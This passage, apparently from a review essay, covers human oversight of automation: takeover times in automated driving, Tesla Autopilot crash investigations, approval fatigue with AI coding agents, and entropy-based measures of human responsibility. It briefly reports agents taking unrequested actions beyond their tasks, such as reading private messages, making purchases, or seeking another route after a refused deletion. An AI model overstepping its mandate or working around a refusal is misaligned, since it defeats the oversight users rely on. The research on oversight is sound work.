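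Tanshi and Söffker then proposed a formula for the time budget. It adds the time needed to perceive the request, an allowance for the driver's experience, time for the demands of the situation and any delay from the side task, then subtracts a little for practice. The time for the situation includes 1.9 seconds for each other road user, 0.2 seconds for each junction and an amount that depends on relative speed. They calculated the unknown terms from the 7 seconds that had worked in two of their situations, so the formula needs to be tested on new situations before a carmaker could rely on it.

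### Fast takeovers and good ones

A carmaker that wanted to advertise a low mean takeover time might find it easiest to warn drivers later, since people respond faster when they have less time. This would lower the mean but make the cars more dangerous. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a low mean should not necessarily be a design target, and that engineers should work on giving drivers enough time.

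Zhang and colleagues also point out that collisions come from the slowest responses. Conditions with a higher mean takeover time also tend to have a wider spread (a correlation of 0.82), so the mean gives some information about slow drivers, but little about rare cases such as a driver who has fallen asleep. For this reason, they did not use their data to recommend a safe time budget.

A fast takeover can still be unsafe. Several of the studies in one review found that drivers with little time or a heavy mental load responded quickly but hazardously, braking or steering violently. A simulator study compared takeover requests made 5 and 7 seconds before an obstacle. Drivers could take over within a couple of seconds in both cases, but with 5 seconds they braked more and had less time to check their blind spots.

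The hazard pictures that Tanshi and Söffker tested had the opposite effect. In the situation with the stationary vehicle, drivers who saw a picture took 3.64 seconds to take over, compared with 2.89 seconds for drivers with the same time budgets and no picture, but they had two accidents rather than six. A designer who looked only at takeover time would have rejected the version with fewer accidents. The accident numbers are small, however, and Tanshi and Söffker treated the delay mainly as extra time that the budget should allow for.

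### Watching the road without acting

At Level 2, the car may not issue a takeover request. The driver is supposed to see the problem herself, and manufacturers try to ensure that she does by checking that her eyes are on the road or her hands are on the wheel. Experiments at Volvo Cars tested whether these checks are enough.

Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, had people supervise a car on a test track for half an hour. The car seemed to drive itself almost perfectly because a safety driver was secretly controlling it from the back seat. It followed another car at up to 70 kilometres an hour until that car suddenly changed lanes, revealing either a rubbish bag or an inflatable dummy car about 60 metres ahead. Drivers had roughly 3 seconds to react, and the test car did not brake or warn them. Of the 76 drivers in this situation, 21 (28 per cent)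 hit the object while looking at it.

These drivers had been told about the system's limits, including objects in the lane, and reminders brought their eyes back to the road when they looked away too much. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) analysed the same 76 drives in more detail. Thirty of the drivers had to keep their hands on the wheel, but they responded no differently from the rest. Some of the drivers without this requirement crashed without ever touching the wheel. All the drivers who crashed reported high trust in the car's ability to handle the situation, and in interviews about 95 per cent of them said they had expected the car to act.

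The drivers gave these reports afterwards, when a driver who had just hit a rubbish bag had a motive to say she had expected the car to stop. Many of those who avoided the object had also expected the car to act, or had been unsure, but unlike the drivers who crashed, most of them realised in time that they had to act themselves. The instructions did not prevent the crashes either, even though 60 of the 76 drivers had received classroom training. Half an hour of faultless driving may have shaped their expectations of the car more than the training did.

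The object was in front of the drivers, so in that sense they had the information they needed. They had little time, but most people in the same position avoided it. The others most plausibly didn't because they expected the car to do so, an expectation that its record had helped to form. Victor and colleagues conclude that designers should either stop relying on the driver or make it unmistakable that she must take an active part.

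Other experiments also support a distinction between where drivers look and how they respond. In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator study, people began to respond to hazards later, and closer to a collision, when they supervised the car than when they drove it themselves. Louw et al. (2016) used fog and side tasks to disengage 75 drivers from the road to different degrees. When a dangerous event began, the groups looked in different places, but these differences disappeared within a second, and the groups did not differ in how often they crashed.

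A clear request seems to help. In another test-track experiment, the car asked drivers to take over before roadworks came into view. All of them took over well before reaching the roadworks, and none crashed. This result isn't directly comparable with that of the Volvo drivers, because the request came early and the situation was different. But it suggests that people who fail to step in on their own may reliably take over when the car tells them to.

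### Tesla's Autopilot

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) found a similar pattern in real crashes. In 2021 it began investigating collisions between stationary emergency vehicles and Teslas using Autopilot, which Tesla classes as a Level 2 system. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) covers 16 crashes with emergency and road-maintenance vehicles. On average, Autopilot gave up control less than one second before the first impact.

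One second is close to the fastest average takeover time that Zhang and colleagues found in any condition, and a car at motorway speed travels about 30 metres in that time. A driver who waited for Autopilot to hand over could do almost nothing. NHTSA counted these as crashes with Autopilot engaged, and it did not claim that Tesla's software switches itself off to avoid blame, although people sometimes cite the finding as evidence of this. Level 2 systems also come with no guarantee of a timely request. The late disengagement matters because it shows that the driver's own observation was the only real safeguard.

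That safeguard failed although the drivers had time to react. In the crashes with video, the scene would have been visible for an average of 8 seconds before impact. Data from 11 of the cars showed that all the drivers had their hands on the wheel, but none took evasive action between 5 and 2 seconds before the crash. Most of these drivers met the car's own standard for attention, since nine of the cars gave no attention alert until the last minute, and four of these gave none at all while Autopilot was last in use.

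By the time it closed the investigation, the regulator had examined far more cases. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports that the hazard had been visible for at least 5 seconds in 59 of the 109 frontal crashes where investigators could measure this. In 82 per cent of the 135 crashes with data on the driver's response, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

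These records cover only crashes, so they leave out drivers who saw a parked fire engine and steered around it. People also hit stationary vehicles when driving without Autopilot. The figures therefore cannot show whether Autopilot made such crashes more common, and NHTSA acknowledged that gaps in Tesla's data left the actual crash rate uncertain.

NHTSA criticized Autopilot's design partly by comparing it with other carmakers' Level 2 systems. If a driver tried to adjust the steering by hand, Autopilot resisted and then switched off its automatic steering. The other systems NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed by themselves. NHTSA thought Tesla's design could discourage people from taking part in the driving, and that the name "Autopilot" could lead them to expect too much of the system. In December 2023 Tesla recalled all its models with any version of Autopilot, after concluding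 that in some circumstances the system's controls might be insufficient for a car that needs constant supervision.

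## Approval requests from AI agents

A driver may get one takeover request in an hour and have only seconds to respond. A programmer working with an AI agent may get dozens of approval requests in an hour. The agent usually waits for her answer, so she has time to think about each request, but so few matter that she may stop reading them.

For example, a user might ask an agent to fix a fault in a web shop's payment page. The agent opens files, changes some lines, installs a missing package and runs tests, although she specified none of these steps. Before a step that could do damage, the software pauses and shows her the command, such as one that deletes a temporary folder. She can approve it, refuse it, or tell the software to stop asking about commands of that kind. Many agents also let her turn off the requests altogether.

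An approval request is like an alarm because it interrupts the user in case the next step is dangerous. Refusing is like acting on the alarm, and approving is like ignoring it. If the software asks before every command, its hit rate and false-alarm rate are both 100 per cent, so the share of requests that are true alarms equals the share of commands that are dangerous. The user then learns nothing about danger from being interrupted and has to judge it from the command.

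Dangerous commands are probably very rare. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, estimates that only 0.8 per cent of the actions agents took through the company's public programming interface were irreversible. Even an irreversible action, such as emailing a customer, is often what the user wanted.

Unlike the operator with only a gas alarm, the programmer can check each request by reading it. In the experiments by Manzey and colleagues, people who could check alarms rarely ignored them, unless other work kept them too busy. But if one command in 1,000 is dangerous and she reads each for ten seconds, she will spend almost three hours reading for each dangerous command. That is worthwhile if the command would erase the shop's customer records, but not if she would lose only ten minutes' work.

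### What users of Claude Code approve

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, August 2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's requests to take single steps. Even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly everything if nearly every step were harmless, so this rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Their settings reveal more about how they treat the requests. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without a request, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with requests switched off.

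Anthropic also tested whether people would notice a dangerous command. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a specially built environment. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

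With so many testers, the margin of error from sampling is only about two percentage points either way. There are more serious doubts about how well the study represents ordinary use. Anthropic ran the study itself and used it to justify replacing most approval requests with an automated check by default on several subscription plans. The testers also weren't working on their own projects. Someone who would refuse to delete her own files might reasonably approve the same command in an environment built for a study. But people who know they are being evaluated may be more careful than usual, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

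The fall from 17 to 5 per cent looks like approval fatigue, a tendency, similar to the cry-wolf effect, to approve without reading after many requests. But repetition may not explain all of the fall, because the testers who got through 50 requests may have approved quickly from the start.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check. This is weak evidence about what caused the difference, because an AI model graded the harm and users were not randomly assigned to the two groups, so they may have differed in experience or in the work they were doing.

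### Plans and single steps

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work. Users reject 39 per cent of plans but only 3 per cent of single steps. Anthropic's figures do not establish that people would supervise better if agents showed them plans instead of commands, because the two differ in content as well as form and the figures do not separate these effects.

The form of an approval request could affect how well users can judge it. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, found that plans and previews of changed lines give users the most information. Most products show a raw command on a single line, which many people without technical training cannot judge. Even a programmer may be unable to tell what a short command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to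 run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but lets any code in the file run. The study examined 290 incident reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the request was uninformative.

But people also have more reasons to reject a plan than a command. The programmer may agree that the payment page needs fixing and still prefer a small repair to the complete rewrite the agent proposes. Once she has approved a plan, most of the commands carry it out, so she has little reason to reject them. Equally attentive users would therefore probably reject a larger share of plans than of commands. We could use the two rejection rates to measure attention only if we knew how many plans and commands deserved rejection.

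Programmers say that how carefully they read an approval request depends on its content. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered questions about approval requests, 48 per cent said they read them carefully, 34 per cent skimmed them and 21 per cent approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". But 77 per cent said they took more care over requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. Respondents may have overstated how careful they are.

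Salerno and colleagues recommend that software let users distinguish between refusing one action and refusing a whole approach. Otherwise, if the programmer refuses to let the agent delete a folder, the agent might look for another way to delete it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes another option, in which the agent finishes a logical unit of work and then shows all the changes together. This gives the reviewer more context and fewer interruptions, but the review comes too late to prevent anything she cannot undo.

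An experimenter could test how the form of an approval request affects people's responses by presenting the same deletion as a raw command, a list of files or one line of a plan, each after the same number of earlier requests.

### Independent experiments

People outside software companies also approve steps they did not ask for. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise a simulated assistant through a scripted day. Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions were necessary for the day's tasks. The other seven, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond those tasks.

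One group decided whether to allow each action. In the second group, an AI model allowed some actions and referred the rest, including all seven unrequested actions, to the user. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| | User decides on every action | AI model screens actions first | User sets rules in advance |
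|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of requests | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions approved when the assistant asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Unrequested actions blocked in total | 60% | 54% | 40% |

The people who set their own rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions until later, and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions. After correction for multiple comparisons, their difference from the group that decided everything was statistically reliable, but their difference from the screened group was not. Participants in all three groups reported a strong sense of control.

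All three groups saw the same description of each action, so wording doesn't explain the difference. The cause is still unclear, because people in the third group saw only the actions covered by their own "ask" rules. Yan also added participants to that group after random assignment ended, although the pattern was similar among those recruited earlier.

Comparing the other two groups is a fairer test of whether fewer requests make people more careful. Fewer requests did not have that effect in this experiment. People who received 10 approval requests approved slightly more actions they had not asked for than people who received 18. But the whole session took about 11 minutes, which may be too short for fatigue to develop.

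Approval rates depended heavily on what the agent asked to do. In the group that decided on everything, 88 per cent approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, but only 21 per cent approved a public post saying that the user was travelling. These requests had the same format, so some of the gap between plans and commands in Claude Code could also come from content. Approving an unrequested action is not necessarily a mistake, as some people may have wanted the $12 travel insurance. Participants also had no real money or data at stake.

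Programmers can also miss errors when they review finished work. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six Python tasks each with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the supplied checks in two, and passed the checks but contained a hidden defect in the other two. Participants knew the checks covered only basic functions, but they found and fixed just 28 of 71 hidden defects. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

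People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they did not. Advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent of the defects and beginners fixed 17 per cent, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

A visible failure may make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a correctly completed task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, and some tasks were much harder than others. Dissanayake and colleagues still found a difference after adjusting for task difficulty, but this result needs to be tested in a larger study.

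### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

People can supervise an agent without approving each step. Anthropic's February study found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (a turn runs from when the agent starts work until it stops), compared with 5 per cent among people with around 10 sessions.

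Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. A new user approves each step beforehand and so rarely needs to interrupt, while an experienced user watches the agent work and steps in when something goes wrong. Interviews with 17 experienced developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar and Passi, 2026) make this plausible. The developers set limits in advance, planned work with the agent, monitored it as it ran and reviewed the results. Someone who does all this may supervise better than someone who approves every request without reading it.

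The same figures could also mean that people supervise less. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users leave the agent alone in more than 90 per cent of turns. They have to watch the agent to interrupt at the right moment, and people are bad at watching a machine that usually works. Many interruptions have little to do with danger. About 32 per cent supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17 per cent came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. If experienced users also give the agent longer tasks, each turn offers more chances to interrupt, and the rate per minute may not have risen.

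People who reach 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the beginning. The study therefore supports the claim that experienced users supervise differently, but not that they supervise better, which would require counting the errors they caught and missed. The finding that experience with AI agents did not help people detect hidden defects is a reason to doubt that they supervise better.

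The agent can also stop and ask a question. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35 per cent of stops), while 11 per cent were for approval or confirmation. Such questions are more like requests to approve a plan than requests to approve a single command, and users may read them more carefully because they are less routine.

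An agent cannot ask about a mistake it has not detected. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Code may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Someone who is used to an agent's helpful questions may also take its silence to mean that nothing is wrong, just as operators assume a system is working properly when its alarm hasn't sounded.

### Detecting errors and preventing harm

Signal detection theory can describe the person as well as the alarm. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, use it to analyse how people detect inaccurate or unfair outputs. A person's sensitivity is how well she can tell errors from correct outputs, and her response bias is how readily she reports an error when the evidence seems equally strong. The task, the system and her own characteristics can affect either. To measure how well she detects unfairness,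 somebody must first choose a standard of fairness, because otherwise there is no right answer to score her against.

This distinction matters for Anthropic's experiment. Let H be the share of dangerous commands that testers refuse and F the share of harmless ones that they refuse. In the simplest version of the theory, sensitivity is

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the curve below it. H fell from about 17 to 5 per cent during the sessions. Suppose F started at 3 per cent, the rate at which real users refuse single steps. There are then at least two possible explanations:

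| | Early in the session | After 50 or more requests |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous commands refused | 17% | 5% |
| Sensitivity if testers still refuse 3% of harmless commands | 0.93 | 0.24 |
| Sensitivity if they now refuse only 0.5% of harmless commands | 0.93 | 0.93 |

If F stayed at 3 per cent, the testers became much worse at telling dangerous commands from harmless ones, perhaps because they stopped reading the requests. Giving them breaks or making the requests clearer might then help. If F fell to 0.5 per cent, they could still tell the commands apart as well as before but had become more reluctant to refuse any of them. Reminding them of the damage a dangerous command could do might then be more useful. We can't tell which happened from the number of dangerous commands they caught.

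Supervision requires someone to detect errors and be able to act on them. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as people deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening to reduce its risks. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. Their framework, partly a response to laws that require human oversight, separates the task from the work of overseeing it.

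Gaube and colleagues distinguish three layers of oversight. For example, if an office uses an agent to reorganise its files, a worker who stops a deletion is doing real-time oversight. A technician who examines a month of deletions and changes the agent's settings is doing systemic oversight. An officer who checks that the agent keeps the records required by law is doing compliance oversight. An approval request relies entirely on real-time oversight, often by a worker whose main job is something else. Gaube and colleagues think oversight needs assigned people with suitable training, time and authority.

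Human oversight can reduce harm in three increasingly demanding ways. The simplest is a handover, in which a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. Error detection requires the person to find faulty outputs and decide whether to override them. Synergy requires the person to correct faulty outputs and leave good ones alone, well enough that the person and the system do better together than either would alone. A programmer who refused every command an agent asked to run would stop all the dangerous ones, but the agent would get no work done.

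The framework is a proposal, and nobody has yet shown that organisations which follow it prevent more harm. It is still useful for judging approval requests because it makes clear that the number of requests a person answers does not measure safety. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but have no real power to do so.

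A person may be able to refuse and still have no useful choice. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone in ten critical situations. A support system let them choose from six, four, two or one of the listed actions, or reject them all. People with one available action chose faster and more accurately than the others, because the system had usually left them the right one. They rejected it only 22 times in about 700 decisions, but rejecting it would not have saved the drone. They also felt less responsible for a crash than people who had more than one action available.

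### Designing a machine for the decisions people hand over

Someone who switches off an AI agent's approval requests is delegating to it, since the agent now acts without her reviewing its choices. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) proves mathematically that the most accurate machine is not always the best one to delegate to.

One of their examples is a shopping agent that has to decide the most its user should pay for an item. The user knows what she needs, the agent knows the state of the market, and neither knows everything. In their numerical illustration, she can distinguish four kinds of purchase and the agent four states of the market. All 16 combinations are equally likely. If the numbers are prices in euros, the right decisions are:

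| | Market 1 | Market 2 | Market 3 | Market 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase A | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Purchase B | 0 | 8 | 40 | 0 |
| Purchase C | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Purchase D | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 |

The loss from a decision is the square of its distance from the right price. The user always gets purchase C right, because the right price is €40 in every market. For the other purchases, her best guess is the average of the row, €12, which gives an average loss of 272.

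A machine designed to be as accurate as possible on its own uses the average of each column, which gives €14, €12, €40 and €10. It does badly on purchase C, and including that row also makes its other prices too high. But the user would handle purchase C herself. A designer who expects this can average only the other three rows, which gives €5.33, €2.67, €40 and €0.

For each kind of purchase c, the user compares her own expected loss with the machine's and chooses whichever is lower. The team's loss is therefore

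L = Σ P(c) × min(L_user(c), L_machine(c)),

where P(c) is the probability of that kind of purchase. The two machines compare as follows:

| Average loss | Most accurate machine alone | Machine designed for the team |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases A, B and D | 73 | 7 |
| Purchase C | 590 | 1,049 |
| All purchases, machine alone | 202 | 268 |
| All purchases, user and machine together | 54.5 | 5.3 |

The machine designed for the team performs worse alone, but it reduces the team's loss by about 90 per cent. Greenwood and colleagues show that this advantage can be arbitrarily large in other cases, and that finding the best delegate is computationally hard in general. A designer could instead observe which decisions users delegate, improve the machine for those and repeat, but this can settle on a design that is not the best.

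The result assumes that the user knows when the machine will do better than she will. If she delegates everything, the team's loss is simply the machine's loss, and the machine designed for the team becomes the worse choice, with a loss of 268 instead of 202. Real users may not delegate so selectively. Yan's participants could settle decisions by category in advance but mostly chose not to, and many experienced Claude Code users approve everything in a session. A designer who specialises an agent for the decisions people should delegate therefore also needs evidence about which decisions they will delegate.

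## Measuring the human share in causing an outcome

An office worker who approves every deletion her AI agent proposes has the final say over each one, but the agent would have deleted the same files if it had acted without asking her. She seems to have contributed less to the result than someone who chose the files herself. Engineers have tried to measure that difference.

The number is meant to measure causal responsibility, which is how much a person's own contribution determined an outcome. This differs from moral responsibility, which means being a fair target of blame or praise. A driver who has a sudden stroke and hits a parked car causes the damage, but few people would blame him. Causal responsibility also differs from role responsibility, which means the duties an employer or a law gives someone. A control-room operator may have a duty to prevent accidents but little power to do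 so.

### The ResQu model

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, define the human share as the part of the variation in what happens that the machine's behaviour leaves unexplained. They measure variation with entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. If a variable X takes each of its values with probability p, its entropy is

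H(X) = −Σ p log₂ p.

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. An event that is 99 per cent certain has an entropy of 0.08 bits, and one that is completely certain has none. The conditional entropy H(X | Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains for someone who knows Y.

Let Z be the action that finally takes place, Y₁ to Yₘ the machine's measurements, Yₐ its assessment of the situation and Yₛ the action it selects. The human share is

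Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y₁ … Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) / H(Z).

The share is 0 if the machine's variables completely determine the action, and 1 if the action is independent of them. The formula becomes simpler when the machine only gives one of two signals and the person makes the decision. Z is then the same as her choice X, and with Y as the machine's signal,

Resp(Z) = H(X | Y) / H(X) = (H(X, Y) − H(Y)) / H(X).

Suppose an alarm in a chemical plant sounds in half of all cases. The operator shuts down the line in 90 per cent of the cases with an alarm and leaves it running in 90 per cent of those without one. H(Y) and H(X) are both 1 bit, and H(X, Y), the uncertainty about the alarm and her action together, is 1.47 bits. Her share is therefore (1.47 − 1) / 1 = 0.47. The same calculation for other rates gives:

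| How often she follows both alarm and silence | Human share |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 |
| 75% | 0.81 |
| 90% | 0.47 |
| 99% | 0.08 |
| 100% | 0 |

Her share is almost a half even though she overrules the machine in only one case in ten, so the share is not simply how often she overrules it. The share also depends on how often the alarm sounds. If the alarm sounded in 2 per cent of cases and she still followed the machine 90 per cent of the time, whether or not the alarm sounded, her share would be 0.91, because most of her shutdowns would then happen without an alarm.

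An analyst can calculate the human share from records of what people did, if the behavior of both the person and the machine was stable over that period. Predicting the share for a new design requires stronger assumptions. In their main example, Douer and Meyer assume that the user is rational, knows how often the machine is wrong, and gives mistakes the same weight as the machine's designers do. They also assume that she has some evidence of her own and that her errors are unrelated to the machine's.

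### How a better machine reduces the share

A rational user with such evidence should need less of it to act when the alarm sounds and more when the alarm is silent. The gap between these two standards should widen as the machine becomes more accurate. With a very accurate machine, her own evidence will hardly ever be strong enough to change her decision. She might then follow the machine 99 per cent of the time instead of 90, which in the plant would reduce her share from 0.47 to 0.08, although she still makes every decision.

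Douer and Meyer prove that, under their assumptions, the human share falls as the machine becomes more sensitive and rises as the person becomes more sensitive. They illustrate this with a weapon system that sorts the objects it detects into targets and non-targets, and a human operator who can order or stop any attack. Twenty per cent of the objects are targets. The operator's share is below 20 per cent if the machine is more than twice as sensitive as she is, and close to zero if it is more than three times as sensitive. If the two are equally sensitive, her share is about 40 to 60 per cent when their sensitivity is high and 60 to 80 per cent when it is low.

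They conclude that a policy of keeping a human "in the loop" can be misleading, since the operator may have the final word and still contribute very little to the outcome. This conclusion is sound but incomplete, because a low share can arise in different ways. One operator may be unable to stop the weapon, while another could stop it at any time but rarely has reason to. The formula can give both the same share, though only the second could prevent an attack she recognised as a mistake.

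### Theoretical, measured and felt responsibility

Real users are not perfectly rational, so *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) compared the model's predictions with what people did and how much they thought they had contributed. Sixty students played quality inspectors, judging from the length of a rectangle whether an item was defective. Defective items tended to be longer, but the lengths overlapped. A red or green light showed a classification system's result. Forty per cent of items were defective. Students gained a point for a correct decision, lost one for rejecting a good item and lost two for accepting a defective one.

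Half the students had an easy version of the task, with a sensitivity of 2.3 standard deviations, and half had a hard version, with a sensitivity of 1. Each student judged 100 items with an accurate system (sensitivity 2.3) and 100 with a poor one (sensitivity 1). The first 50 items with each system were mainly for practice. Afterwards the students answered three questions about their own contribution on a scale from 1 to 7.

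In a second experiment, 30 other students did the hard version with two accurate systems. One had the threshold that suited the students' costs. The other had a much lower threshold, so it caught 99.6 per cent of defective items but also flagged 65 per cent of good ones, and only about half its red lights were correct.

| Student's own sensitivity | System | Theoretical share | Measured share | Felt contribution (1–7) |
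|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | Poor | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Poor | Accurate | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Good | Poor | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Good | Accurate | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Poor (second experiment) | Accurate, suitable threshold | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| Poor (second experiment) | Accurate, very low threshold | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

The theoretical and measured shares rose and fell together across the six conditions, with a correlation of 0.98, but they were not equal. Students with poor sensitivity and a well-matched accurate system had a share of 46 or 43 per cent, when a rational user would have had 12. In both experiments, the students and the system together reached a sensitivity of only 2.0, compared with 2.3 for the system alone, so the students would have done better to ignore the rectangle and follow the light. Douer and Meyer attribute this to students overestimating their own ability relative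 to the system's. Repeating the result with a new group makes it more convincing, although all the participants were Israeli students doing a simple task.

How much students felt they had contributed also followed their measured share closely, with a correlation of 0.94. This shows that students could tell which system they had contributed more with, but it does not support Douer and Meyer's claim that people judged their contribution quite accurately. A rating of 2.5 out of 7 has no exact equivalent in entropy, so it does not show whether students thought their share was 12 per cent or 46. Their ratings also depended more on how good they thought the system was than on their measured share.

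Drivers might misjudge their contribution more than these students did. In *Whose Responsibility, Humans or Automation?*, Li, Cui and Hsieh (2024) propose that users overestimate their own contribution and underestimate the machine's. They built a simulated self-driving car to test this.

### Judging a single past event

An average share can be a poor guide to what happened on a particular day. *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applied the model to an Israeli dairy where 30 sensors indicate when milk containers are empty and ready for cleaning. About once a month, a sensor fails and gives a false alert. If the operator then starts the cleaning, detergent ruins about 5,000 shekels' worth of milk. If he checks the container first and it is empty, the delay costs 750 shekels.

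More than 99.97 per cent of the alerts are correct. The operators thought they could tell from memory whether a container was empty about 90 per cent of the time. Even when an operator's memory contradicts an alert, the container is empty in 99.8 per cent of cases, so the expected cost is about 11 shekels for starting the cleaning and about 748 for checking. A rational operator therefore always starts the cleaning. Because the alert completely determines his action, his share in causing the outcome is zero, although managers at the dairy held operators responsible for spoiled milk.

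The calculation treats all the operator's memories as equally reliable. On these figures, checking would be worthwhile if what he remembered were about 600 times as likely with a full container as with an empty one. A 90 per cent reliable memory gives a ratio of only 9, but a clear memory of filling the container ten minutes ago might well give 600. An operator who started the cleaning despite that memory would be in a different position from one who started it without that memory, but the average share would be zero for both.

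Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, developed separate measures for single events. They begin with the Swiss bank UBS, which lost more than $2 billion through unauthorised trading in 2011 after failing to act on a warning from its own systems. Its chief executive resigned. They judge whether someone should have followed a warning by asking how much of the information behind the decision came from that person and how reasonable the decision was.

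Let xₐ be the probabilities that a rational person would give to each possible state of the world using all the information she had. Let xₐS be the probabilities based only on the system's information, and xₐH those based only on her own. The human share in the information is

Resp(xₐ) = D(xₐ, xₐS) / (D(xₐ, xₐS) + D(xₐ, xₐH)),

where D is the Jensen-Shannon distance, a measure of how different two sets of probabilities are, from 0 to 1. The share is high if her own information would have led to nearly the same probabilities without the system.

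In the paper's example, a system looks for signals, which make up 20 per cent of all items. It flags an item, and the flag alone implies a 72 per cent chance that the item is a signal. The person's own observation alone implies a 1 per cent chance, and the two together imply 8 per cent. The system's estimate is at a distance of 0.58 from the combined estimate, and the person's is at a distance of 0.16. Her share in the information is therefore 0.58 / (0.58 + 0.16), or about 79 per cent, although the system is generally more accurate than she is.

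She rejects the flag, and the item turns out to be a signal. To measure how reasonable this was, Douer and Meyer compare the expected value U of her action x with that of the best available action x*:

Reasonableness = e^U(x) / e^U(x*).

Rejecting had an expected value of 7.6 points, and accepting had −8.4. Rejecting was the best choice, so it scores 1 despite the bad result. A person who always decided this way in the same situation would be wrong 8 per cent of the time.

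A technical weakness of the reasonableness score is that it depends on the units used for costs. With the low alarm threshold at the gas plant, ignoring an alarm had an expected cost of about €560 and answering it about €720. Answering scores practically zero if an analyst enters these costs in euros, but 0.85 if they are entered in thousands of euros. An investigator would need a reason for choosing one scale over another before using the score to call someone's conduct unreasonable.

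### The counterfactual alternative

Another measure of causal responsibility for past events relies on what would have happened if people had acted differently. A person's share is

1 / (N + 1),

where N is the smallest number of changes to the situation, mainly to what others did, that would have made her act decisive. If a committee of 11 votes 6 to 5, each member of the majority was already decisive, so N is 0 and the share is 1. If all 11 vote the same way, five others would have to change their votes first, so the share is 1/6.

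For the office worker who approves a deletion, N is 0 because the agent would have kept the files if she had refused. Her share is therefore 1, whether she studied the list for ten minutes or clicked without looking. If she and the agent almost always agree, her average share in the ResQu model could be close to zero. The two results are compatible because the counterfactual measure concerns her power over this deletion, while the ResQu model measures how much her choices usually vary independently of the agent.

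Douer and Meyer object that the counterfactual measure is deterministic and applies to a known set of actions, while a designer needs an average over uncertain future events. They add that people and machines are rarely full substitutes or full complements. The objection about known actions has less force in an investigation, where the actions have already happened. Their own later measures also depend first on who determined the outcome. If a car brakes automatically with no involvement from the driver, they set the human contribution at zero. They apply the information measure only where the person's choice decided the action.

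*Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) takes a related approach, using a model of causes and effects. It defines how blameworthy an action is relative to an alternative, and divides blameworthiness between the parties according to what each could know. This would distinguish a worker who had seen that a file was important from one whose screen showed only "Run clean-up?".

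### Random choices, careful agreement and the designer

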